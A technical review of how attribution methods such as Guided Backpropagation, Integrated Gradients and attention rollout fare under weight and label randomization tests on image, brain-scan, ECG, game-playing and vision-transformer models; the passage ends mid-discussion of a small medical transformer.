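# Weight and label randomization tests of attribution methods outside image classification

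## Two randomization tests and what they showed on image networks

An attribution method scores each input feature for its part in one prediction of a machine-learning model. The features can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review or the columns of a table. For images, the scores form a saliency map, in which bright areas mark the pixels with the highest scores. People use these maps to check what a model relies on. For example, they might check whether a network that grades X-rays responds to the bone or to a marker in the corner of the film.

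An attribution map can look sensible while depending very little on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this problem. One replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, and the other retrains the model on shuffled labels. In both, the experimenter checks whether the explanation changes. On image classifiers, the explanations from some popular methods barely changed. Other researchers have since run the same tests on brain scans, game-playing agents, text classifiers and tabular models. The image experiments left open whether the insensitivity comes from the attribution methods, convolutional architecture, image data or how the experimenters ran the tests, and the later results bear on that question.

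### How attribution methods compute their scores

Let $f(x)$ be the score that a model gives to one class for an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$. The simplest attribution method, the vanilla gradient, assigns feature $i$ the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the class score changes with that feature. Gradient times input multiplies this derivative by the feature's value $x_i$. Both methods suffer from saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes how a feature can change the prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero, because the function is flat around that input.

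Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by collecting gradients along a path. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information (for images usually an all-black one), and the method averages the gradient over the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The factor in front of the integral, $x_i - x'_i$, is the input multiplier. The scores of all features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and any feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets a score of zero, whatever the network. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. For the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, Sarpong and Commey calculate that a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives each feature half the credit, while a baseline of $(1, 0)$ gives all of it to the second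 feature.

Guided Backpropagation is the vanilla gradient, except that the backward pass also discards negative gradients at each ReLU unit. ReLU units pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. The result is usually a crisp, clean picture. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the class score over each of that layer's feature maps, uses the averages as weights in a sum of the maps, and keeps the positive part as a coarse heat map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps. SmoothGrad averages the attribution maps for many noisy copies of the same input.

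LIME and KernelSHAP query the model but don't need its gradients. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example with some words or image regions missing, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores. KernelSHAP also fits a linear model to masked inputs, but weights them so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values when all possible masks are used. A feature's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory, is the average change in the model's output from adding that feature when features are added in random order.

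### The parts of a transformer

The image networks in the 2018 experiments were mostly convolutional. A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture, so a unit in a low layer responds only to a small neighbourhood of pixels. Transformers, which dominate language processing and compete with convolutional networks on images, cut text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and images into patches (small squares). An embedding layer then turns each token or patch into a vector of numbers. In text models, gradient methods therefore produce one score for every dimension of every token's vector, and the analyst has to combine these into a single score per token, by summing them or by taking the length of the vector they form.

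Each later layer updates every token's vector with an average of information from all tokens, weighted by the attention weights. Some researchers treat these weights as explanations, taking them from a single layer or multiplying them through all the layers, as in attention rollout. A residual connection (or skip connection) around each step adds the step's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layer unchanged, whatever the layer's parameters are. Finally, the classification head, which has one or more layers, turns the final vectors into class scores. Many developers use a pretrained network and add a new, randomly initialized head.

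### The two tests, step by step

The weight randomization test computes an explanation for an input to a trained model, replaces weights with random numbers, recomputes the explanation for the same input, and measures how similar the two are. Adebayo and colleagues ran it in three forms. Full randomization replaces every weight at once. Cascading randomization replaces the weights layer by layer from output to input, with a comparison at each step, which gives a curve of similarity against depth. Single-layer randomization replaces the weights of one layer and keeps the trained weights in all the others, which isolates how much the explanation depends on that layer.

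In the label randomization test, the experimenter permutes the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labeled 8, and trains the same architecture on them. A large enough network can memorize the shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained each model until it got more than 95 percent of them right, though it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its explanations with those of a model trained on the true labels, using the same test images. In their medical example, if an explanation stays the same after diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans, it did not depend on the link between scan and diagnosis.

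Three measures score how similar two attribution maps are. Spearman rank correlation sorts the pixels in each map by score and compares the orders, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It can use the raw scores or their absolute values, which treat strong evidence against the class the same as strong evidence for it. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch through their means, variances and covariance. The third measure is the correlation between the two maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each block of a picture. To calibrate the measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with Gaussian noise. All the measures came out within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly positive value does indicate some shared structure.

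Passing is necessary for an explanation to be useful, but far from sufficient. For example, a procedure that ignored the model and returned new random scores on every call would pass both tests. Passing is still necessary because nobody can use an explanation to debug a model's weights if it stays the same when those weights are randomized.

### What happened on image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, whose top five predictions included the right label 93.9 percent of the time. They randomized its weights in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time. They also trained a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). The two MNIST models reached test accuracies of 99.2 and 98.7 percent.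 For the weight test, the researchers drew new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. The label test covered only the small models.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test. Their maps did not change on any architecture or dataset, however much of the network was randomized. For an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's age from skeletal X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map of the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with entirely random weights. The label test changed Guided Backpropagation's map slightly, but after training on shuffled labels the map still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so an analyst who saw only that map would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

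The vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Randomizing the weights changed their maps, and so did randomizing the labels, which broke Grad-CAM's maps into disconnected pieces.

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an earlier workshop paper by the same group (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), conjectured why a random network can still produce a recognizable picture of a bird. It argued that explanations mostly capture low-level features, and that a network's architecture fixes much of these before any training. The paper cited Alain and Bengio, who trained a linear classifier on the features of an untrained convolutional network and got a test error of only 2 percent on MNIST. If random filters preserve that much of the image, a map that traces what they preserve will resemble the image too.

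*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* adds two small calculations. For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ the gradient is simply $w$, so random weights give white noise. Integrated Gradients gives the input difference multiplied by $w$ (the published derivation carries a stray factor of one half, which makes no difference here), so random weights give a noisy copy of the image. The other calculation concerns one convolutional layer with a single 3×3 filter $w$, followed by ReLUs and a sum over all positions. The gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is then

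$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 for a ReLU that is switched on and 0 for one that is off. In a uniform region neighbouring ReLUs are all in the same state, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At an edge the pattern of on and off differs from its surroundings, and the gradient differs with it. No training enters into this; any filter will do. It is a good account of where the edges come from. It is a weaker account of why the methods part ways, since it concerns the plain gradient, and the plain gradient passed on the deep networks. For Guided Backpropagation the authors point instead to theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that the method partly recovers the input image and, under certain conditions, does so with random Gaussian weights as well.

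An edge detector is an image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness. It has no trained weights or training data, so neither test can affect it. In the paper's best-known comparison, Adebayo and colleagues put its output next to saliency maps of Inception v3. The two looked strikingly similar, especially for Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which had failed the tests. They also multiplied an input image by the edge detector's output, and the result looked much like a Guided Backpropagation map. An object's edges often lie where a person expects the evidence to be, so a viewer who sees the outline of a junco, a small songbird, under the label "junco" is likely to take the outline as the reason for the prediction.

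### Integrated Gradients: one result, two verdicts

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fell between these groups, and the dispute over them matters for every later use of the tests. In the workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues took absolute values of the scores before computing the rank correlation. On the MNIST convolutional network, the correlation for Integrated Gradients stayed close to 1 as they randomized successive layers, which counts as failing the test.

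*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply by two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, traced that number to the set-up. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and the baseline was also black, so those pixels score zero on any network. Shared zeros inflate the rank correlation of absolute values. Two random positive vectors of MNIST size correlate at more than 0.8 when the same half of their entries are zero in both. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was random and settled at about 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from the input multiplier. With random weights, the scores amount to the image times a random vector, and two such products, for the same image and different random vectors, had an average correlation of 0.424 in their simulation. When they kept the signs,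 the correlation fell to zero, and the scores on parts of a digit 8 flipped from positive to negative as the layers became random.

The full paper reported both the signed and unsigned versions, and both effects also appeared on Inception v3. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The shape of the bird stayed visible after several more blocks were randomized, and the unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and the HOG correlation all reflected this. Adebayo and colleagues found the same with shuffled labels, where the signs changed but the structure of the input remained. The same Integrated Gradients maps can therefore pass when judged by their signed values and fail when judged by eye.

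Both verdicts are defensible, but they concern different uses. People who use saliency maps mostly look at them as pictures, often in absolute values, and the outline can mislead them. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledge this by calling for more careful visualization, and they limit their claim to Integrated Gradients on MNIST, without asserting that attribution methods deserve trust. The outline persists because the multiplier is the image itself, which randomizing the network does not change. In a text model, the multiplier is a learned embedding, which randomization can also destroy.

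### Limits of the tests

Randomizing a network from the output downwards destroys less than it appears to. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) treats a partly randomized network as trained lower layers with random layers on top. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful explanation must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization. Differences in activation strength also survive. When one group of activations is ten times as strong as another of the same size, the paper's formula gives the weaker group about a 3 percent chance of contributing more under random weights. Residual connections carry further information past the random layer, and in ResNet-34, an image network built around them, the class scores before and after randomizing a layer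 remained clearly correlated. A faithful explanation should therefore stay somewhat similar after randomization. In an occlusion test that blurred the highest-scoring patches of an image and measured how far the prediction fell, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients. Binder, Weber and colleagues would keep the randomization test as a yes-or-no check for any effect at all, but they reject it as a way to rank methods.

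The test's result also depends on the task. On MNIST the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a correct map and the map of a random network may both show the digit, and their agreement is weak evidence about the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, treat the task as a causal confounder because it determines both the trained model and the test images, and they built tasks on which the two maps should differ. In one, a network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, they put two ImageNet pictures side by side and let only one determine the label; a fine-tuned ResNet18 reached an accuracy of about 0.77. On these tasks Guided Backpropagation, like the vanilla gradient, gave maps that differed visibly from those of a random network and picked out the relevant object. The evidence consists mainly of example maps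 judged by eye. It refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model, but it offers no reassurance about tasks that resemble plain MNIST. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that even a carefully done test may be too weak to separate the existing methods.

Noise and the choice of measure can affect the score. SSIM contains a covariance term that falls to zero for a map of uncorrelated noise, so a noisy method can appear more sensitive than it is, and gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) averaged each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing. The gradient-based methods then looked less sensitive, and the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. These shifts are small,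 so noise accounts for only part of the gap. Randomizing the layers from the input upwards had a larger effect. Guided Backpropagation's explanations changed clearly, though they barely change in the usual order. The researchers also tried a variant that replaces pairwise comparison with a measure of how much the entropy of the scores rises after full randomization. It ranked Guided Backpropagation above the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad, and every method they tested passed when it was used as a yes-or-no check.

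## Convolutional networks on brain scans and game screens

One way to find out how much of the insensitivity comes from photographs is to test convolutional networks on other inputs. Two groups did roughly that, one with brain scans and the other with video games. The brain-scan study reused most of the attribution methods from the 2018 experiments. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed most clearly in the 2018 experiments, ranked near the top in the brain-scan study. The game study kept picture-like input but used perturbation methods, which alter parts of the input and measure how the output changes.

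### Decoding mental states from fMRI

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and measures blood oxygen in each as a proxy for neural activity. Researchers train models to tell from a scan what a person was doing or feeling, then use attribution methods to find out which voxels mattered to the model's prediction. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) ran both randomization tests on nine such methods and three datasets in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*. Two datasets came from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans, with 44 randomly selected people in each. In one, a motor task, people tapped their fingers, squeezed their toes or moved their tongue. In the other, a working-memory task, they looked at pictures of bodies, faces, places or tools. In the third dataset,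 58 people felt a hot stimulus on the forearm in some trials and thought about a break-up while looking at a photo of their ex-partner in others.

Each input was a three-dimensional map of one trial, giving the estimated strength of each voxel's response. The models were 3D convolutional networks, which slide small cubes of weights through the volume. Each convolution fed into batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a common mean and spread, and then a ReLU. A final fully connected layer produced the class probabilities. Thomas and colleagues compared 192 configurations per dataset and kept the best. All three selected networks were very small by the standards of image classification.

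| Dataset | People | States to tell apart | Convolutional layers | Filters per layer | Test accuracy | Shuffled labels: training / validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and rejection | 58 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 89.3% | 94.9% / 55.3% |
| Motor | 44 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 96.2% | 76.0% / 22.5% |
| Working memory | 44 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 77.8% | 84.0% / 17.5% |

For the weight test, they created a new copy of each architecture with all its weights random. This avoids Binder and colleagues' objection to the cascade, that trained lower layers still carry information upwards. For the label test, they trained on shuffled labels for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), ten times the usual maximum, so that the networks would memorize them. The motor network learned only about three quarters of its shuffled labels, below the 95 percent that Adebayo and colleagues required. But its validation accuracy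 was close to the 20 percent expected by chance, so it had learned almost nothing about the actual task.

The nine methods fall into three families. Sensitivity analyses, which measure how strongly the output responds to each voxel, include the vanilla gradient (in absolute values), SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Thomas and colleagues introduce gradient times input as an extension of the gradient, but in the results it behaved like the reference-based methods, which compare the input with a neutral reference input. The reference-based methods include Integrated Gradients, here averaged over an all-zero baseline and the dataset mean; DeepLift, which traces the difference between the outputs for the input and the reference back through the layers; and DeepLift SHAP, which averages DeepLift over 50 baselines drawn at random from the data. The third family, backward decomposition,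 contains only layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which splits the output among the units of each lower layer in turn, so that the shares always add up to the output.

To compare two maps, Thomas and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much the value of a voxel in one map reveals about its value in the other:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

The mutual information between two maps is zero when they are independent. It captures any kind of dependence, including cases where high scores in one map go with strongly negative scores in the other. Because the scores are continuous, the estimate used the distances between each voxel's pair of scores and the three nearest other pairs. Low values after randomization count in a method's favour.

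The vanilla gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and DeepLift SHAP had lower mutual information than the other methods in both tests. In the same study, the researchers also measured faithfulness by setting the highest-scoring voxels to zero, up to half the brain, and noting how soon accuracy fell to chance. To check agreement with other evidence, they compared the maps with a standard regression analysis of the same scans and with a meta-analysis of 13,459 neuroimaging publications.

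| Method | More sensitive than DeepLift to weights and labels | Comparatively faithful | Agrees with other brain evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | yes | no | yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | yes | no | yes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | yes | no | yes |
| SmoothGrad | no | no | yes |
| Gradient times input | no | yes | no |
| Integrated Gradients | no | yes | no |
| LRP | no | yes | no |
| DeepLift SHAP | yes | yes | no |
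| DeepLift | (baseline) | yes | no |

Thomas and colleagues summarize this as an advantage for sensitivity analyses. That is fair on average, but SmoothGrad, a sensitivity analysis, did not meet the threshold, while DeepLift SHAP, a reference-based method, did.

A Bayesian regression compared each method with DeepLift, and a method counted as better if the 94 percent interval for the difference excluded zero. A "no" in the first column therefore means only that the method did not clearly beat DeepLift. It does not show that the maps stayed the same. The paper's introduction recommends DeepLift and Integrated Gradients partly because they did well in the randomization tests, which is hard to reconcile with its own table of results. The study in effect uses the test to rank methods, a use that Binder and colleagues reject.

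Variation between random seeds is unlikely to explain the drop. Thomas and colleagues trained ten networks per dataset from different random starting points, and the attributions varied little from one network to the next. The difference between trained and random networks therefore reflects the training.

### Why Guided Backpropagation came out differently

On ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation produced the same map no matter how much of the network was randomized, and it beat the vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients in an occlusion test. On fMRI data, it was more sensitive to the weights and labels than most methods, but it did worse than Integrated Gradients when the researchers removed the voxels it ranked highest. So a single property of the method, such as discarding negative gradients, can't explain both sets of results.

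The number of filters seems to explain the difference from the Inception v3 result better than depth does. Inception v3 has many more layers than these networks, but Guided Backpropagation also failed on the small MNIST networks in the 2018 experiments, including one without convolutions, so a shallow network is not enough to make it pass. The partial recovery of the input that Nie, Zhang and Patel described probably needs many random filters, so that their individual differences average out. With four or eight filters per layer, the map would depend much more on which filters the random draw produced.

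The brain maps also lack the sharp outlines of photographs. The researchers who collected the pain and rejection data had smoothed them with an 8 mm kernel on a 2 mm grid, so neighbouring voxels have nearly the same value, and Thomas and colleagues note that fMRI signals are strongly correlated across space. The one-layer calculation in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* shows that a random network's gradient map gets its structure from edges in the input, and a smooth input has few. This explains why no outline survives, but it is only a partial explanation. If Guided Backpropagation really recovered its input, it could recover a smooth activation pattern as well as it recovers a picture of a bird, and the match would show up in the mutual information.

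Batch normalization explains little of the difference between the two cases, since Inception v3 uses it too. A newly created network starts with default normalization statistics rather than those gathered in training, which changes how many ReLUs activate, but there is no evidence on how much that matters here. Separately, Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to the range from −1 to 1 before comparing them and conceded that this could hide peculiarities of some methods. Mutual information doesn't depend on the scale of the maps.

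That leaves the choice of measure, which matters most for the methods that failed on fMRI. Suppose a method multiplies the input $x_i$ by a gradient. The trained network gives voxel $i$ the score $x_i g_i$ and the random network gives it $x_i g'_i$, where $g_i$ and $g'_i$ are independent and average zero. The expected product of the two scores is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_i g_i \cdot x_i g'_i] = x_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[g_i]\,\mathbb{E}[g'_i] = 0,$$

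so a signed correlation between the maps will be close to zero. But both scores tend to be large where $|x_i|$ is large and small where it is small. Knowing one score therefore says something about the size of the other, and the mutual information is positive. This is the same ambiguity that divided Adebayo and colleagues from the inventors of Integrated Gradients, with mutual information on the side of the unsigned measures. It would put gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and LRP at a disadvantage on any data, since all of them carry the input into the score. The vanilla gradient and Guided Backpropagation have no such factor.

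Noise probably also helped some methods pass. The vanilla gradient passed here, but its smoothed version, SmoothGrad, did not. DeepLift SHAP draws its baselines at random, so if the draws differ between the trained and the random network, that difference alone adds some dissimilarity. Hedström and colleagues found a similar but small effect of noise in tests on images.

### The ranking reverses on heartbeats

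An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity and, like a brain map, contains no objects. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, tested 12 attribution methods on one-dimensional convolutional networks trained on 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients. Each input was a single representative heartbeat measured by eight leads. The researchers trained ten ResNet networks for each of nine diagnoses, each with 22 convolutional layers and batch normalization. To save computing time, they ran the cascade on only one network, a detector of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm). They compared maps by Pearson correlation, which keeps the signs of the attributions.

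The correlation fell for every method within the first three steps, at the same rate as the network's accuracy. It reached nearly zero for most methods, including gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift. It declined more slowly for the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation, which kept some correlation even when the whole network was random.

These results nearly reverse the fMRI results. Methods that multiply by the input did worst on fMRI but well here, while the vanilla gradient and Guided Backpropagation did the opposite. The calculation above predicts the change for methods that multiply by the input, because the random signs in their maps cancel out under a signed correlation. The explanation for the other two methods is less certain, but absolute gradients have no signs to cancel, so any part of the heartbeat where both networks have large gradients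 will keep the correlation above zero. The networks in the two studies also differ in depth and residual connections, so the measure may not explain the whole reversal.

Arends and colleagues also measured how well maps from separately trained networks correlate, as a baseline for the randomization results. The mean correlation across random starting points was 0.82 for SmoothGrad and only 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM, with most methods between 0.41 and 0.65. When the baseline is only 0.29, a fall to nearly zero after randomization is small and is weak evidence in the method's favor. SmoothGrad's correlation did not fall to zero, but this is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because SmoothGrad did best in a different test. When the researchers disturbed the 30 percent of each ECG with the highest scores, using SmoothGrad's scores reduced the network's area under the ROC curve the most,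 to about 0.50, which is chance. Using scores from Grad-CAM, whose correlation did fall to nearly zero, left it at 0.92.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain waves from the scalp. Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) found that LRP and gradient times input both pass the randomization tests on EEG, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of large pretrained EEG models, cites their work to justify using the two methods. On fMRI, by contrast, neither method did better than DeepLift.

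### Game-playing agents and perturbation maps

Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that use gradients. Perturbation methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they seem less likely to pick up a pattern from the architecture. Huber, Limmer and André (2022) believed that their paper, *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, was the first to compare different perturbation methods in a randomization test on any kind of model. They trained four deep Q-network agents, one each for MsPacman, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. Agents of this type play Breakout and Space Invaders well and the other two games badly. Each network takes the last four frames of the game, in grey and shrunk to 84×84 pixels, and outputs a Q-value for every possible action, which estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now.

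Huber and colleagues compared five ways of disturbing the screen:

- Occlusion Sensitivity slides a small black square over the screen and scores each position by how far the Q-value of the analysed action falls.
- Noise Sensitivity blurs a small circle and adds up the squared changes in the Q-values of all actions.
- SARFA, designed for game-playing agents, gives a region a high score if covering it makes the chosen action less attractive while leaving the other actions' relative values alone.
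- RISE covers the screen with random masks, 1,000 in this study, and scores each pixel by the average Q-value when that pixel is visible.
- LIME deletes superpixels (groups of similar neighbouring pixels) rather than single pixels, and the study used three segmentation algorithms to draw them.

All of these depend on settings such as patch size, so the researchers tried 4,918 combinations and chose among those that took no more than three seconds per map. They tuned the settings on a separate measure of fidelity rather than the randomization test, because they thought that test could identify methods that don't work at all but couldn't rank the others.

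In their 2021 preprint, Huber, Limmer and André ran the cascade on 1,000 states from each game. It had five steps, starting with the two fully connected layers and then moving through the three convolutional ones. At each step they compared the new map with the original, using the three similarity measures from the 2018 experiments.

Randomizing a network's weights can reverse the sign of a map without changing which regions stand out. This can happen when a random output layer reverses the sign of the evidence for the chosen action. Huber and colleagues therefore compared each new map and its negative with the original and kept the higher similarity. This test is stricter than a plain signed comparison because a completely reversed map counts as unchanged. It does not account for the case Sundararajan and Taly described on MNIST, where only some parts of the digit changed sign.

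They also checked that their measures gave low values for unrelated maps. Across 100 pairs of random maps, the average rank correlation, SSIM and HOGs similarity were 0.0087, 0.0136 and 0.0096 when the scores came from a uniform distribution, and 0.0093, 0.0374 and 0.0087 when they came from a Gaussian.

Most of the methods clearly depended on the learned weights, about as much as the best gradient methods did in the 2018 experiments. Noise Sensitivity and LIME were the exceptions, and Huber and colleagues could explain both.

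Noise Sensitivity's saliency maps barely changed when the researchers randomized the output layer. The method differs from Occlusion Sensitivity in two ways, which they tested separately. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference, but scoring only the analysed action, rather than all actions, made the maps depend much more on the weights. The researchers attribute the original method's weak dependence to its formula, which measures any general disturbance in the outputs rather than a change in one action.

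A short calculation shows how this happens. Let $h$ be the activations of the last hidden layer for the original screen, $h'$ the activations for the blurred one, and $W$ the weights of the output layer, with one row per action. Noise Sensitivity gives the blurred region the score $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W(h-h')\rVert^2$. If the entries of $W$ are random, independent and average zero, with variance $\sigma^2$, then for $m$ actions the expected score is

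$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,m\,\sigma^2\,\lVert h-h'\rVert^2.$$

The random weights contribute only a constant factor, and what remains is the size of the disturbance in a hidden layer that is still fully trained. The change for a single action $a$ is $w_a \cdot (h-h')$, where $w_a$ is that action's row of $W$. This change averages zero under random weights, and its value depends entirely on the weights drawn. The insensitivity therefore comes from squaring the changes and summing them over all outputs, and it would arise in any classifier whose explanation did the same.

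LIME did poorly only on the HOG measure, and it did well on rank correlation and SSIM. LIME divides the screen into superpixels before it queries the agent, and it gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. Randomizing the agent can therefore change the scores but not the superpixel boundaries, which appear as hard edges in the map. HOGs record edges, so Huber and colleagues reasonably conclude that the high HOG correlation is weak evidence about whether LIME depends on the weights. The constant outlines can still mislead someone who judges the map by eye, as the edge detector's output can in the ImageNet experiments.

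Passing the randomization test did not guarantee that a method was accurate. Huber and colleagues also started from a fully disturbed screen, restored its pixels 84 at a time in order of their attribution scores, and measured how quickly the agent's output recovered. When they used random noise as the disturbance and the advantage of the chosen action over the others as the output, maps of random numbers scored as well as any of the five methods on Frostbite and Space Invaders. No method did well in every version of this check.

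### How far the data explain the difference

The Atari result weakens one simple explanation of the 2018 findings, that convolution and edges together are enough to make attribution maps insensitive to a model's weights. The agents were convolutional, and game screens have hard edges on a mostly plain background. Occlusion Sensitivity with a black square also gives black regions the same score whatever the weights, because covering black with black changes nothing. These regions are comparable to the black pixels of MNIST. The maps of most methods still changed. Where maps stayed similar, the similarity came from a specific part of the method, such as LIME's superpixels or a sum over all actions.

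The fMRI result suggests that the data are one factor, but it can't separate their effect from that of other differences. Compared with the ImageNet experiments, Thomas and colleagues also used far smaller networks and a different similarity measure, and they judged methods against DeepLift rather than against an unchanged map. Binder and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same attribution methods performed very differently when the model and task varied. The swap between fMRI and ECG fits that pattern, though the similarity measure also varied. A cleaner comparison would run Guided Backpropagation on brain maps with a network as wide as an image classifier, and score the same attribution maps with both mutual information and signed correlation. If the attribution maps still changed under random weights, the data would be the most likely reason.

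## Vision transformers under randomized weights

The tests on brain scans and game screens changed the data but kept the convolutional network. Vision transformers make it possible to change the network instead, because they classify the same kinds of images as the 2018 networks without sliding small filters over them. If convolution causes the insensitivity, transformers should show less of it or none.

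A standard vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture of 224×224 pixels into 196 patches and adds one extra token, the classification token, which belongs to no patch. Let $x_l$ be the token vectors that enter block $l$. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the block computes

$$x'_l = x_l + \mathrm{Attention}(x_l), \qquad x_{l+1} = x'_l + \mathrm{FeedForward}(x'_l)$$

Tokens exchange information only in the attention step, because the feed-forward layer processes each token separately. After the last block, the classification head takes only the classification token as input.

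### Attention rollout and its blind spots

In the attention step, three learned weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The queries $Q_l$ and keys $K_l$ determine the attention matrix

$$A_l = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_l K_l^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of a query vector. Each row of $A_l$ holds the attention weights with which one token averages the values, and these weights sum to 1. Each block has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights.

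Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to trace how information from the patches reaches the top of the network. It averages the attention matrices over the heads and multiplies them through all $L$ blocks:

$$R = \frac{A_L + I}{2}\cdot\frac{A_{L-1} + I}{2}\cdots\frac{A_1 + I}{2}$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. Dividing by 2 assumes that the residual connection and the attention step contribute equally to each token, whatever their actual sizes. The map is the classification token's row of $R$, without that token's own entry.

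This formula implies that rollout is insensitive to several parts of the model. Rollout uses only attention matrices, and the last of these, $A_L$, depends only on the vectors entering the last block and on that block's query and key weights. The last block's value weights, its feed-forward layer and the classification head are applied after $A_L$ is computed, so randomizing all three leaves the map exactly the same. If every weight in the head were set to zero, the model would give the same scores to every image. Rollout would still produce its usual map, while a perturbation method such as KernelSHAP would give every patch a score of zero.

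For the same reason, rollout cannot distinguish between classes. The class enters the computation only in the head, so rollout gives identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a picture containing both. This is a problem even if attention weights count as explanations, which researchers who study text models dispute.

The formula also predicts what happens further down a cascade. Suppose the top $m$ blocks are random and the lower ones still trained, and let $R_{L-m}$ be the product for the trained blocks. Every factor above it has non-negative entries and rows that sum to 1, so the new map is a weighted average of the rows of $R_{L-m}$. If the new weights are small, each random attention matrix is close to the uniform matrix $U$, whose entries all equal one divided by the number of tokens. Since $U \cdot U = U$, the $m$ random blocks together contribute

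$$\left(\frac{U+I}{2}\right)^m = 2^{-m} I + (1 - 2^{-m})\,U$$

With three random blocks, the map is therefore a weighted sum of one eighth the classification token's row in the trained part and seven eighths the average of all the trained rows. It contains almost no random noise. How much it differs from the original map depends on how much the trained rows differ from one another, and multiplying more attention matrices together tends to make the rows more alike.

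A cascade that randomizes weights starting at the output will make rollout look insensitive at first, on any data. This follows from how rollout works and the order of randomization, and doesn't depend on convolution or image edges. Binder and colleagues' objection to the cascade applies especially strongly here, because the trained lower blocks determine almost everything that the upper blocks can average.

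Randomizing the whole network at once avoids this problem, but if all $L$ attention matrices are close to uniform, every patch gets nearly the same score and the map is almost flat. The ranking of the patches then depends on tiny differences, and some similarity measures barely change when the ranking does.

### Why cosine similarity misleads

Angelakis (2026) ran into this problem in *qZACH-ViT* with a very small transformer for medical images. The network has about 250,000 parameters and two transformer blocks, and it averages over the patches instead of using a classification token. Angelakis built an explanation into the network, so that each patch gets a score for the class after each block. The class score is exactly a weighted average of these patch scores, with a weight of 0.25 on the first block and 0.75 on the second. A softmax over the 196 patches then turns the scores into a map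 with no negative values.

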